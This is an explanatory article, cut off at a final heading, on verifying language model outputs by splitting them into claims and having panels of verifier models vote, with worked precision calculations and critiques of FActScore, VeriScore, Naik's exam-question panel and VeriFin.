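# Checking language model outputs claim by claim with several independent verifiers

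## How a panel of verifiers accepts or rejects a claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate. Researchers call the inaccurate part hallucinated content. Some use the term for false statements, while others use it for statements that a given source document does not support, even if they are true.

One way to check a language model's output is to split it into single factual statements, or claims, and give each claim to several other models, called verifiers. Each verifier returns its own verdict. The verifiers that judge the same claim form a panel, and an acceptance rule combines their verdicts into one decision to accept or reject the claim.

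### One verdict for a whole paragraph

Suppose a model answers a question about the Suez Canal like this:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. A company founded by Ferdinand de Lesseps built it. Ships pass through three locks on the way. Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956.

Four of the paragraph's five claims are true, but the claim about locks is false because the canal runs at sea level and has none. A checker that must give one verdict on the whole paragraph can either reject it, which discards four true claims without identifying the false one, or accept it, false claim included. A score of 80% is more accurate than either verdict, but a reader still can't tell from it which claim to leave out.

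Verdicts on whole texts also depend heavily on length. If a model's claims are true 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer of three claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of twenty claims has a 64% chance. The model is equally reliable in both cases, but counting faulty answers makes it look more than four times worse on the longer answers.

A checker that reads a long passage in one go also tends to miss a single wrong detail. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes this in tests on news summaries. The errors missed when the whole summary was read at once were mostly small: two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, a writer the article never names. Hobbs and Hinson are both founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, a checking system that combines several verifiers, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

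### How often current models add unsupported content

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard with current figures for grounded summarization, in which a model has to summarize a document using only what the document contains. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects from law and medicine to sports, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and tells it to infer nothing and use no outside knowledge.

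The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in the leaderboard's table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson quote. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are shares of summaries, not of claims. Vectara's detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the leaderboard counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The rate leaves out articles that the model being tested declined to summarize. Each summary therefore gets one verdict from one verifier, and that verifier's mistakes directly affect the rate. If a typical summary made ten claims and errors were independent, a 10% rate would mean that about 1% of claims were unsupported.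 The figures are good evidence that leading models still add unsupported material when given the source, but they don't reliably measure how much.

### From text to decision

Claim-by-claim checking begins with decomposition, which splits a text into statements that a verifier can judge on their own. The first sentence about the canal contains two claims, so it must be split. "Ships pass through three locks on the way" must be reworded as "Ships pass through three locks in the Suez Canal" because the original sentence doesn't identify the waterway. Methods range from prompting a language model with a simple instruction to using splitters trained for the task.

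The designer then decides what the verifiers see. In reference-free checking, they see only the claim and judge it from what they learned in training. In grounded checking, they also see a source, which may be a document from the user or passages retrieved by a search tool. Adding a source changes the difficulty of the task and also the question, which becomes whether the source supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true. For example, a grounded verifier given an encyclopedia article printed in 1911 should reject the claim that Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956, because the article doesn't support it, though a reference-free verifier should accept the claim because it is true.

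Each verifier judges the claim without seeing the other verdicts, because it might otherwise repeat them and its vote would add little. The verdict can be a plain yes or no, a choice between supported, contradicted and not mentioned, or a probability that the system compares with a threshold. Hobbs and Hinson, for instance, counted any probability of 0.5 or more as "supported" when they tested their verifiers individually.

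Under a majority rule, the panel accepts a claim if more than half of the verifiers do. Under a unanimity rule, the panel rejects a claim if any verifier does. A weighted rule gives more weight to the more reliable verifiers and accepts a claim if its total score passes a threshold. Statistical methods for estimating reliability predate language models. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published one that estimates the error rates of individual observers.

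A panel's rules can treat acceptance and rejection differently. In GauntletScore, a contradiction counts only if two verifiers agree on it. The system skips a third, more expensive verifier when the first two both find the claim supported with high confidence.

A system can delete rejected claims, rewrite them from the source, mark them with a warning or send them to a person. The best choice depends partly on the kind of error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) profiles 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations. Of these, 42.4% were wrong numeric thresholds, 23.7% were errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. Deleting a claim because of a wrong threshold can remove a recommendation that was otherwise right, while correcting the number would keep it. However, correction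 assumes that the panel was right to reject the claim.

### The basic measures

Four counts describe everything a panel does to a set of claims. Let *a* be the number of true claims it accepts and *b* the number of false claims it accepts. Let *c* be the number of true claims it rejects and *d* the number of false claims it rejects. Then:

- **Factual precision** of the accepted claims = *a* / (*a* + *b*)
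- **Coverage** = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)
- **False acceptance rate** = *b* / (*b* + *d*)
- **False rejection rate** = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

Factual precision is the share of true claims in any set of claims. For the rejected claims, it is *c* / (*c* + *d*), which is low for a good panel. In grounded checking, "supported" and "unsupported" replace "true" and "false" throughout.

A false acceptance rate of 30% means that the panel accepts 30% of the false claims, not that 30% of the accepted claims are false. When most claims are true, far fewer than 30% of the accepted ones are false. Many studies instead report balanced accuracy, the mean of *a* / (*a* + *c*) and *d* / (*b* + *d*). It gives true and false claims equal weight however rare the false ones are, but two panels can get the same score even if one errs mainly by accepting false claims and the other by rejecting true ones.

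### A worked example

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are true and 200 are false, and that each verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These rates are realistic. When Hobbs and Hinson ran two of their commercial verifiers singly, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and about 33% of unsupported ones.

A single verifier accepts 720 of the 800 true claims (90%) and 60 of the 200 false ones (30%), so 92.3% of the 780 claims it accepts are true. It rejects the other 80 true claims and 140 false ones, so 36.4% of the claims it rejects are true.

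Now let three verifiers vote, and assume that their errors are independent. A majority accepts a claim if all three accept it or if exactly two do, and there are three ways to pick the two. For a true claim the probability is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

and for a false claim it is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216.

Under unanimity only the first term of each sum remains. The panel accepts 72.9% of true claims and 2.7% of false ones.

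| Panel | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Coverage | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 720 | 60 | 78.0% | 92.3% | 36.4% |
| Three independent verifiers, majority | 778 | 43 | 82.1% | 94.7% | 12.5% |
| Three independent verifiers, unanimity | 583 | 5 | 58.9% | 99.1% | 52.7% |
| Three verifiers that always err together, either rule | 720 | 60 | 78.0% | 92.3% | 36.4% |

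Majority voting improves on the single verifier in every column. Requiring unanimity reduces the number of false claims accepted from 60 to 5, compared with the single verifier, but raises the number of true claims rejected from 80 to 217. More than half of the claims rejected under unanimity are true, so anyone who took a rejection to mean that a claim was false would be wrong more often than right.

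The more accurate the original text is, the larger the share of rejected claims that are true. If 95% of the original claims were true, 84% of the claims the unanimous panel rejected would also be true.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* breaks down 606 instances that automatic checking had flagged. Only 284 were real hallucinations, while 235 (39%) were mistakes by the verifier and 87 were cross-source deviations or version mismatches. Repeated flags were a better, though still weak, sign of hallucination. Entries flagged in all four arms of the experiment were hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for entries flagged in just one.

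The choice of rule depends on whether accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one does more harm. The majority panel has the highest balanced accuracy, at 87.8%, compared with 85.1% for the unanimous panel and 80.0% for one verifier. But it also accepts eight times as many false claims as the unanimous panel. That difference probably makes unanimity the better rule for a leaflet on drug doses, and someone can check the rejected claims by hand. For a first draft that an editor will read, it is hard to justify a unanimous panel that rejects two claims in five.

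### When more verifiers help

The gain from majority voting is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half of the time and the voters err independently, adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right toward certainty. If each voter is right less than half of the time, adding voters lowers that chance.

The verifiers in the example meet the first condition. They are right on 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. If nine of them voted independently and the majority decided, 97.6% of the accepted claims would be true, and almost none of the rejected claims would be.

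Independence is by far the harder condition to meet. The unanimous panel accepts only 2.7% of false claims because 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, but multiplying the rates is valid only if one verifier's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to make the same mistake. If three verifiers always accept the same false claims, the panel is no better than a single verifier and uses three times the compute, as in the last row of the table.

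A panel can lose much of the benefit of voting even when its verifiers aren't copies of each other, if the same claims are hard for all of them. Suppose that half of the 200 false claims are blatant and no verifier accepts them, while the other half are plausible and each verifier accepts 60% of them. Each verifier still accepts 30% of the false claims overall, so testing it alone would give the same error rates as before. If the three verifiers judge each plausible claim independently, the majority accepts 64.8% of the plausible claims, which is 32.4% of all the false ones and slightly more than a single verifier accepts. This happens because each verifier is right less than half of the time on the plausible claims, and the jury theorem implies that a majority vote is then wrong more often than a single verifier. Factual precision falls back to 92.3%, the same as with one verifier.

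Unanimity holds up better in this case, but it still accepts 10.8% of false claims, compared with 2.7% in the independent calculation. Factual precision drops from 99.1% to 96.4%.

Tests on real models show a similar shortfall. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

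## Splitting a text into claims: from FActScore to trained splitters

Verifiers can judge only the claims they receive, so the quality of the claim list matters as much as the verifiers' vote. Given the same sentence, one widely used prompt can produce two claims and another eleven. Most current methods for splitting text into claims build on FActScore, a 2023 measure of factual precision.

### FActScore and its biographies

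*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) splits machine-written biographies into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse to check as single claims, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

An answer's score is its factual precision, the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers. The formula rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions.

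Min and colleagues prompted three systems to write a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, generated a list of facts from each biography, and freelance annotators corrected it. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same material, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote the biography.

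InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Irrelevant facts lowered the score just as unsupported ones did. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. All three systems made more errors toward the end of each biography. These systems are long out of date, but the procedure is still the usual starting point.

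Annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its estimates of FActScore were off by less than 2%. But false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in the overall score, so a checker can estimate it closely and still misjudge many individual claims. Such a checker would be a poor member of a panel of verifiers.

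### SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore's splitter leaves pronouns as they are. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example output "His notable film credits include The Game." A verifier that sees only this claim can't determine who "his" refers to.

Wei and colleagues published SAFE in 2024 to extend the method to other subjects. A language model splits the text, rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, and checks whether the claim is relevant enough to verify. The evidence comes from Google searches instead of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues, whose own method competes with SAFE, report that the relevance check also threw out claims worth checking, and that GPT-4 needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another.

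That method, VeriScore, resolves references while splitting the text. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. It extracts no claims from advice, opinions or fiction. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." remains one claim, and the search results must support all three of its parts.

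VeriScore also uses SAFE's correction for models that score well by writing very little. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and precision, *P*, is their share of all its claims, recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the typical number of claims for that kind of prompt. The final score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With *K* = 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but an F1 of 67%.

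Three raters compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. But the test favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content and Song and colleagues had switched off SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The result shows that VeriScore filters out opinions and vague statements, but it doesn't show that the verdicts on the remaining claims are more accurate.

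When VeriScore rejects a claim, the usual reason is missing evidence. People who judged 320 of its extracted claims against search results found that the results supported 55% and contradicted fewer than 3%. The results were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore also counts as unsupported. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected.

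### One sentence, three lists

Suppose a text introduces the Suez Canal and continues: "It opened in 1879 after ten years of work and is one of the greatest feats of engineering in the world." The canal opened in 1869, so the date is wrong. Applying each method's rules by hand gives lists like these:

| Method | Claims |
|---|---|
| FActScore | (1) It opened in 1879. (2) It opened after ten years of work. (3) It is a feat of engineering. (4) It is one of the greatest feats of engineering. (5) It is one of the greatest feats of engineering in the world. |
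| SAFE, before the relevance check | The same five, with "The Suez Canal" in place of "It" |
| VeriScore | (1) The Suez Canal opened in 1879 after ten years of work. |

If a verifier rejects only the claim containing the wrong date, factual precision is 80% with SAFE's list and 0% with VeriScore's. SAFE's list isolates the error, but three of its five claims repeat the same praise. VeriScore's list leaves out the praise, but its only claim contains both the wrong date and the ten years of work, so rejecting it also discards correct information.

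Trivial claims distort the score in the same way. If six of a text's eight claims are true, its factual precision is 75%. A splitter that adds four trivial truths, such as "Egypt is a country" and "1869 is a year," raises it to 10 of 12, or 83%, although the text still contains the same two errors. Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" among the claims SAFE produced. Factual precision figures from different splitters are therefore not comparable, even when the verifiers are identical.

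The text itself can also be padded with claims that have no bearing on the prompt. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to evaluate five methods for training models to be more factual. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions, for every model that answered at length. Those drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims removed by the model that judged relevance were in fact irrelevant. One of the five training methods gave a higher reward the more true but irrelevant statements an answer contained.

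### Three tests for a list of claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose judging a splitter by its list, before any verifier sees it. Both work at Microsoft Research. Their three tests are:

- **Entailment:** if the text is true, every claim on the list must be true as well.
- **Coverage:** the list must contain everything in the text that someone could verify, and leave out the rest.
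- **Context:** each claim must keep enough of its surroundings to get the verdict that the original statement deserves.

They measure coverage by counting pieces of information instead of sentences. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes," a splitter might extract that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes. Counting by sentence would treat this sentence as covered, even though both numbers that a verifier could check are missing.

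Their test for context adds all the missing context to a claim, looks up evidence for both versions and checks whether the verdicts agree. The verdicts can differ if, for example, a text reports that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter writes only "John Smith supports government regulations." A search may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or health care, and the verifier will then reject the claim even though its source sentence was accurate. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount passes without a fuller name, because only one court fits.

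Metropolitansky and Larson leave out atomicity, the requirement that a claim contain only one fact, because splitting has no natural end point. A claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but further splitting could produce claims such as "California exists."

Their own splitter, Claimify, removes unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguity, then extracts claims. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model it used. This keeps wrong guesses about meaning from reaching the verifiers, but leaves those sentences unchecked.

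### Does finer splitting give better verdicts?

A verifier has less to overlook in a small claim, so splitting a text more finely should help. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) provides some of the evidence for this. Its checker, HallDetect, splits a summary into claims and has a small model compare each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source, from the whole document down to single sentences. A claim's score is the highest probability of support in any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction in any piece. HallDetect flags the whole summary if even one claim scores zero or less.

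The same small model caught 51.7% of unfaithful news summaries when it compared each whole summary with the whole article. HallDetect caught between 96.1% and 100%, depending on which language model did the splitting. However, the share of flagged summaries that were actually unfaithful fell from 83.3% to between 58.0% and 64.3%, so roughly two flags in five were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues also point out that HallDetect splits the source as well as the summary, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from splitting into claims.

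Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared splitters that range widely in how finely they divide a text, and trained their own to suit a particular verifier. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the claim lists of a model fifty times its size. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated several lists for each sentence and each list was rewarded on three equally weighted criteria: a valid format, a verdict from the verifier close to the known correct label, and claim quality, which another model judged with a checklist.

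The results average six test settings, which range from single sentences to long answers:

| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, an earlier trained method | 1.66 | 64.7% |
| Distill and Align | 8.14 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.6% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 64.3% |

The finest and the coarsest splitter did worst. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since DyDecomp ran with its own verifier and some of the figures for the two prompts came from an earlier study. But the gap between the two prompts is also large in the settings that Magomere and colleagues ran themselves. On single sentences by ChatGPT, FActScore's prompt produced 11 claims per sentence and led to a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, while VeriScore's prompt produced about three claims and led to 82.3%.

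Part of this gap comes from the number of claims, because a sentence passed the single-sentence tests only if the verifier accepted all of its claims. If a verifier accepts 95% of true claims and its errors are independent, a fully correct sentence passes 90% of the time with two claims but only 57% of the time with eleven. The small model also split far more finely than Min and colleagues' annotators, who used the same definition and ended up with 4.4 facts per sentence. The result is therefore evidence against excessive splitting by a weak model more than against atomic facts as such.

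Splitting too little has the opposite effect. On long answers by Microsoft Copilot, the verifier accepted 92% of the answers that should have failed when it checked DyDecomp's coarse claims, and 50% when it checked the trained splitter's claims. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a broad claim is less likely to find evidence against one detail in it. Even so, balanced accuracy on these answers was no higher than 57% with any splitter, and guessing would give 50%.

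Training for a particular verifier raised balanced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over prompting the same model. But when training left out the imitation stage and the checklist, the model learned to write fewer, broader claims, and its F1 on a test set of general-knowledge answers fell from 68.6% before training to 64.9%. With the full training, F1 was 67.2%, still slightly below the untrained model. This matters for a panel because a splitter that suits one verifier may not suit the others.

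In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether splitting an answer into claims helps when one model does both the splitting and the checking in a single call. Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared answers with a reference text. In one condition they listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, and in the other they judged the answer as a whole with a similarly detailed rubric. The test used three datasets, each with 200 questions and 400 answers.

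On questions with several correct parts (the ASQA dataset), judging the whole answer was more accurate than judging it claim by claim for all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and used fewer tokens. GPT-4.1 got 72.0% of the labels right when judging whole answers and 56.5% when judging claims. Half of the answers were correct but incomplete, and Zhang labelled these "partially supported," but a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. When GPT-4.1 instead split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, its accuracy rose to 93.3%.

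On common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, checking claims was ahead by only 0.5 to 3.3 points for all four models. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. With those labels, checking claims was ahead by one or two answers for each of the three models tested, which is too few to rank the methods.

Zhang's results apply only partly to claim panels, because each model saw the whole answer in both conditions, whereas a panel's verifiers often see one claim at a time. They do show that such a panel checks for false statements and will miss omissions, so a summary that leaves out a drug's main side effect can pass with every claim accepted.

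### Keeping the context

Rewriting claims so that they stand alone requires extra model calls and can introduce errors. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) skip this step in *ContextCheck* by giving the verifier the text's earlier sentences as well as the source. Their verifier, another Llama model with eight billion parameters, can then judge "Its body is made of titanium" because an earlier sentence names the phone.

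On sentences that depend on earlier ones in summaries of broadcast interviews, ContextCheck had a balanced accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 83.8% for the best open competitor and 93.1% for GPT-4.1. Context accounts for only part of its lead over the open competitor. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ContextCheck without the earlier sentences, its F1 on summaries of council meetings fell from 92.2% to 88.6%. F1 reached only 93.5% when GPT-5 first rewrote the sentences to stand alone, so a verifier that has learned to use context gains little from standalone claims.

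The interview and meeting tests are probably easier than real use, because Yin and colleagues kept only sentences that four language models labelled the same way, which removed the doubtful cases. Three of those models had also labelled training data. On 14 standard benchmarks of standalone sentences, ContextCheck led the next best open verifier by about one point.

Sentence-level checking requires less work from a panel, since each verifier gives one verdict per sentence instead of two or more. FINCH-ZK, a system that compares a text with other models' answers, also works with sentence-level blocks. The drawback is that a single verdict has to cover both the true and false facts in a sentence, which is the problem Min and colleagues started from.

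*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps claims small but verifies related ones together. Its model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and marks its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges the group directly. Otherwise it runs a search for the group and writes a short note on the results, which later verdicts can reuse.

Zheng and colleagues report the false acceptance rate, which they call the false support rate. On 6,954 human-labeled claims, Qwen3-8B accepted 89.7% of the unsupported claims without their training or a search tool, and 35.9% with both. FActScore, VeriScore and SAFE, all running on the larger GPT-4.1, accepted 47.4%, 50.3% and 65.6%.

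Most of the improvement came from training and search, because without grouping the rate was still only 39.4%. Grouping helps more by saving work than by preventing errors. EAVer needed about three searches per answer across the two test sets, while SAFE needed 107. But because the claims in a group share notes, one misleading search result can affect every verdict in the group, so errors on related claims are less likely to be independent. The verifier also still accepts more than a third of unsupported claims, which the rest of a panel would have to catch.

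### Errors that no verifier can catch

A language model may correct an error as it splits the text. If the text gives 1879 as the year the canal opened and the splitter writes 1869, every verifier will correctly accept the claim, while the wrong date stays in the text. Oukelmoun and colleagues wrote HallDetect's prompt to prevent this by telling the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong or contradictory, and not to fix or rephrase anything. They did not compare this prompt with an ordinary one, so how often splitters silently correct errors remains unknown.

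A claim copied word for word from a text may not make sense on its own. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the main weak point of their system, because a "she" separated from the name it refers to can appear to contradict the source. A designer could keep the exact wording and also give the verifiers the preceding sentences, as ContextCheck does.

If a splitter misses a claim, a system that builds a new text from accepted claims will omit it, whether it was true or false. A system that removes only rejected claims from the original text will leave the missed claim in place, and readers will assume that it passed the check. HallDetect, for example, extracts at most ten claims from a text, so a long answer may contain statements that it never examined.

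These losses can outweigh the errors of a strict panel. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 200 of which were false, the unanimous panel accepted only five false ones. If the splitter misses 5% of all claims, ten false ones never reach a verifier, and the panel still accepts about five of the remaining 190. A system that removes only rejected claims therefore leaves 15 false claims in the text instead of five, and adding verifiers can reduce only the five that the panel accepted.

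If the splitter distorts a claim, every verifier checks the distorted version. For example, if it drops the podcast from the sentence about John Smith, three verifiers may all reject the claim with good reason. Because all three rejections come from the same splitting error, their agreement looks like stronger evidence against the text than it is.

Published error rates for verifiers usually leave out such mistakes. Zheng and colleagues score a verdict only if the claim resembles one on the annotators' list, so a false claim that the splitter missed does not count as a false acceptance. On their human-labelled test set, the F1 for matching that list was 74.2% for EAVer, 46.6% for VeriScore and 31.0% for FActScore. Many mismatches are superfluous claims rather than missing ones, but F1 doesn't separate the two.

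Splitters are also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A second run may therefore recover some claims the first one missed, although two runs of the same model probably miss many of the same claims.

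## Accepting only what three models agree on: a test on 78 exam questions

Multiple-choice questions make a panel's vote easier to study because no text has to be split into claims first. Naik (2024), in *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation*, used them to test a panel of three models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 questions, with answers, in the style of India's civil service exam. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately and without any source. The panel accepted a question only if all three agreed. Two experts decided which of the 78 items were correct, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

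Claude therefore both wrote the questions and served as one of the three verifiers. If it got a date wrong when writing a question, it probably made the same mistake when answering, so its vote was a weaker check than the other two.

Each item also contained more than one claim. One question contained three statements about India's Cabinet Secretariat: that it was established in 1947, who heads it, and what it does. The eight answer options were combinations of these statements. The models chose different options, partly because "established" can mean the formal creation of an office or the start of its work, so the panel rejected the item.

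The eight-option format makes unanimity look better than it would on single claims. Two verifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no claim always agree. If three mistaken verifiers picked at random among the seven wrong options, all three would agree only one time in 49. Real mistakes cluster on the tempting options, so the true rate is higher, but disagreement still exposes errors that a yes-or-no vote would hide.

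### What the panel accepted and rejected

The panel accepted 45 items, and 43 of them (95.6%) were correct. The paper's outcome table lists 19 of the 33 rejected items (57.6%) as correct too. That makes 62 correct items in all, but Naik's text reports 57.

The most likely explanation is that the table's labels for correctly and wrongly rejected items are swapped. Switching them gives 14 correct items among the 33 rejected, and 57 correct items in total. Naik's F1 for the panel, in which recall is the share of correct items accepted, supports this. With 57 correct items, F1 is 2 × 43 / (45 + 57) = 0.843, the published value, while 62 would give 0.804.

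| | Outcome table as published | With the two labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items before checking | 62 of 78 (79.5%) | 57 of 78 (73.1%) |
| Correct items among those accepted | 43 of 45 (95.6%) | 43 of 45 (95.6%) |
| Correct items among those rejected | 19 of 33 (57.6%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Gain in precision | 16.1 points | 22.5 points |
| False acceptance rate | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| False rejection rate | 30.6% | 24.6% |

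Naik's claimed improvement, from 73.1% to 95.6%, holds only if the figures in the second column are correct. If the published table were right instead, the improvement would be more than a quarter smaller. In both versions, at least two in five of the rejected items were correct.

The panel also did not correct any questions. It raised precision by discarding 42% of them, so an exam writer who wanted 100 accepted questions would need to draft about 173.

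### Two models, three models, or two out of three

Naik compared three acceptance rules and gave a 95% confidence interval for each, which is the range of values for the true precision that are reasonably compatible with the result. The counts for the two-model and two-out-of-three rules can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Items accepted | Correct among accepted | 95% confidence interval |
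|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both agree | 49 | 46 (93.9%) | 83.5% to 97.9% |
| Three models, all agree | 45 | 43 (95.6%) | 85.2% to 98.8% |
| At least two of three agree | 61 | 53 (86.9%) | 78.4% to 92.3% |

If all three models agree on an item, any two of them also agree on it, so adding the third model could only remove items from the accepted set. It removed four, three correct and one wrong, which accounts for the whole difference between 93.9% and 95.6%.

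Naik found no statistically significant difference between the two panels (p = 0.265) and took this as a sign of diminishing returns from extra verifiers. But the test was far too small to detect a difference of that size. Each panel would have to accept nearly 3,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting it with separate sets of questions.

Relaxing the rule to two out of three had a clearer effect. It let in 16 more items, ten of them correct and six wrong. Since 57 items were correct overall, four of the 17 still rejected were correct. The share of correct items was therefore 96% where all three models agreed, 63% among the 16 added items and 24% among those rejected. These differences are approximate, because the published figures for two out of three are inconsistent. The published interval differs from the roughly 76% to 93% expected for 61 items, and the published F1 doesn't match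 the counts.

Claude and GPT-4o agreed on 89.7% of items, Claude and Llama on 85.9%, and GPT-4o and Llama on 87.2%. If these percentages refer to the answers chosen, all three models gave the same answer on at least 64 items, yet the panel accepted only 45. Perhaps the shared answer also had to match the one Claude had supplied with the question, but Naik describes no such step. The percentages include agreement on wrong answers as well as correct ones, so they can't show that the models were independent enough to catch each other's errors, although Naik reads them that way.

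The panel separated good questions from bad ones. Of the 45 questions it accepted, 43 were correct, compared with 14 of the other 33, a gap much too large to put down to chance. But 78 questions are too few to show how reliable an accepted question is, since the interval for three models runs from about one error in 80 accepted questions to one in seven. The questions also come from one author model and one exam. Naik replaced a smaller Llama model after it did poorly in initial testing, and if that testing used the same questions, the results somewhat overstate the panel's performance.

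### Cross-examination and calculation

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier method in which an examiner model questioned the model that had made a claim. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before accepting or rejecting the claim. It had no source to consult and looked for contradictions in the answers. In one example, a model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, then named Hymenaeus when the examiner asked directly.

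Across four sets of factual questions, the examiner caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. In Naik's test, at most 58% of rejected claims were false, though the material was different. The same model can both make the claims and examine them, using different prompts, so the gain doesn't depend on a second model's knowledge. This also means that cross-examination is likely to miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

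*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) replaces the final vote with a calculation to check numerical answers about company accounts. A language model first identifies the figures and formula a question needs. The system then takes the figures from machine-readable tags in the company's filing, and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all hold, accepts the answer if it satisfies the equations to within rounding. VeriFin abstains if a figure or formula is missing, whereas Naik's verifiers had to choose an answer even when every option was wrong.

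Hall and colleagues ran VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations, so its factual precision was 100% in each, but the number of answers it accepted ranged from 10 to 560. When all *n* accepted answers are correct, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 69.2% for 10 answers and 99.3% for 560. Naik's panel accepted 45 items, and even if all of them had been correct, the lower end would have been 92.1%.

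A test can also have many accepted answers but few errors to catch. The 560 accepted answers came from GPT-5.5, which got only three of that set's 600 questions wrong, so VeriFin had just three chances to accept an error. It also rejected all 460 wrong answers that the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same questions, which is much better evidence that it catches errors. However, 37 of the 40 GPT-5.5 answers it rejected were correct.

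The choice of tests also somewhat favored VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from calculations declared in the filings, which VeriFin can read directly, and 19 of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's list of definitions were specific to another of the test sets. The approach works only for claims that can be expressed as a formula applied to figures in a known document, which excludes most of what a language model writes.

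### Where a commercial network's accuracy figure comes from

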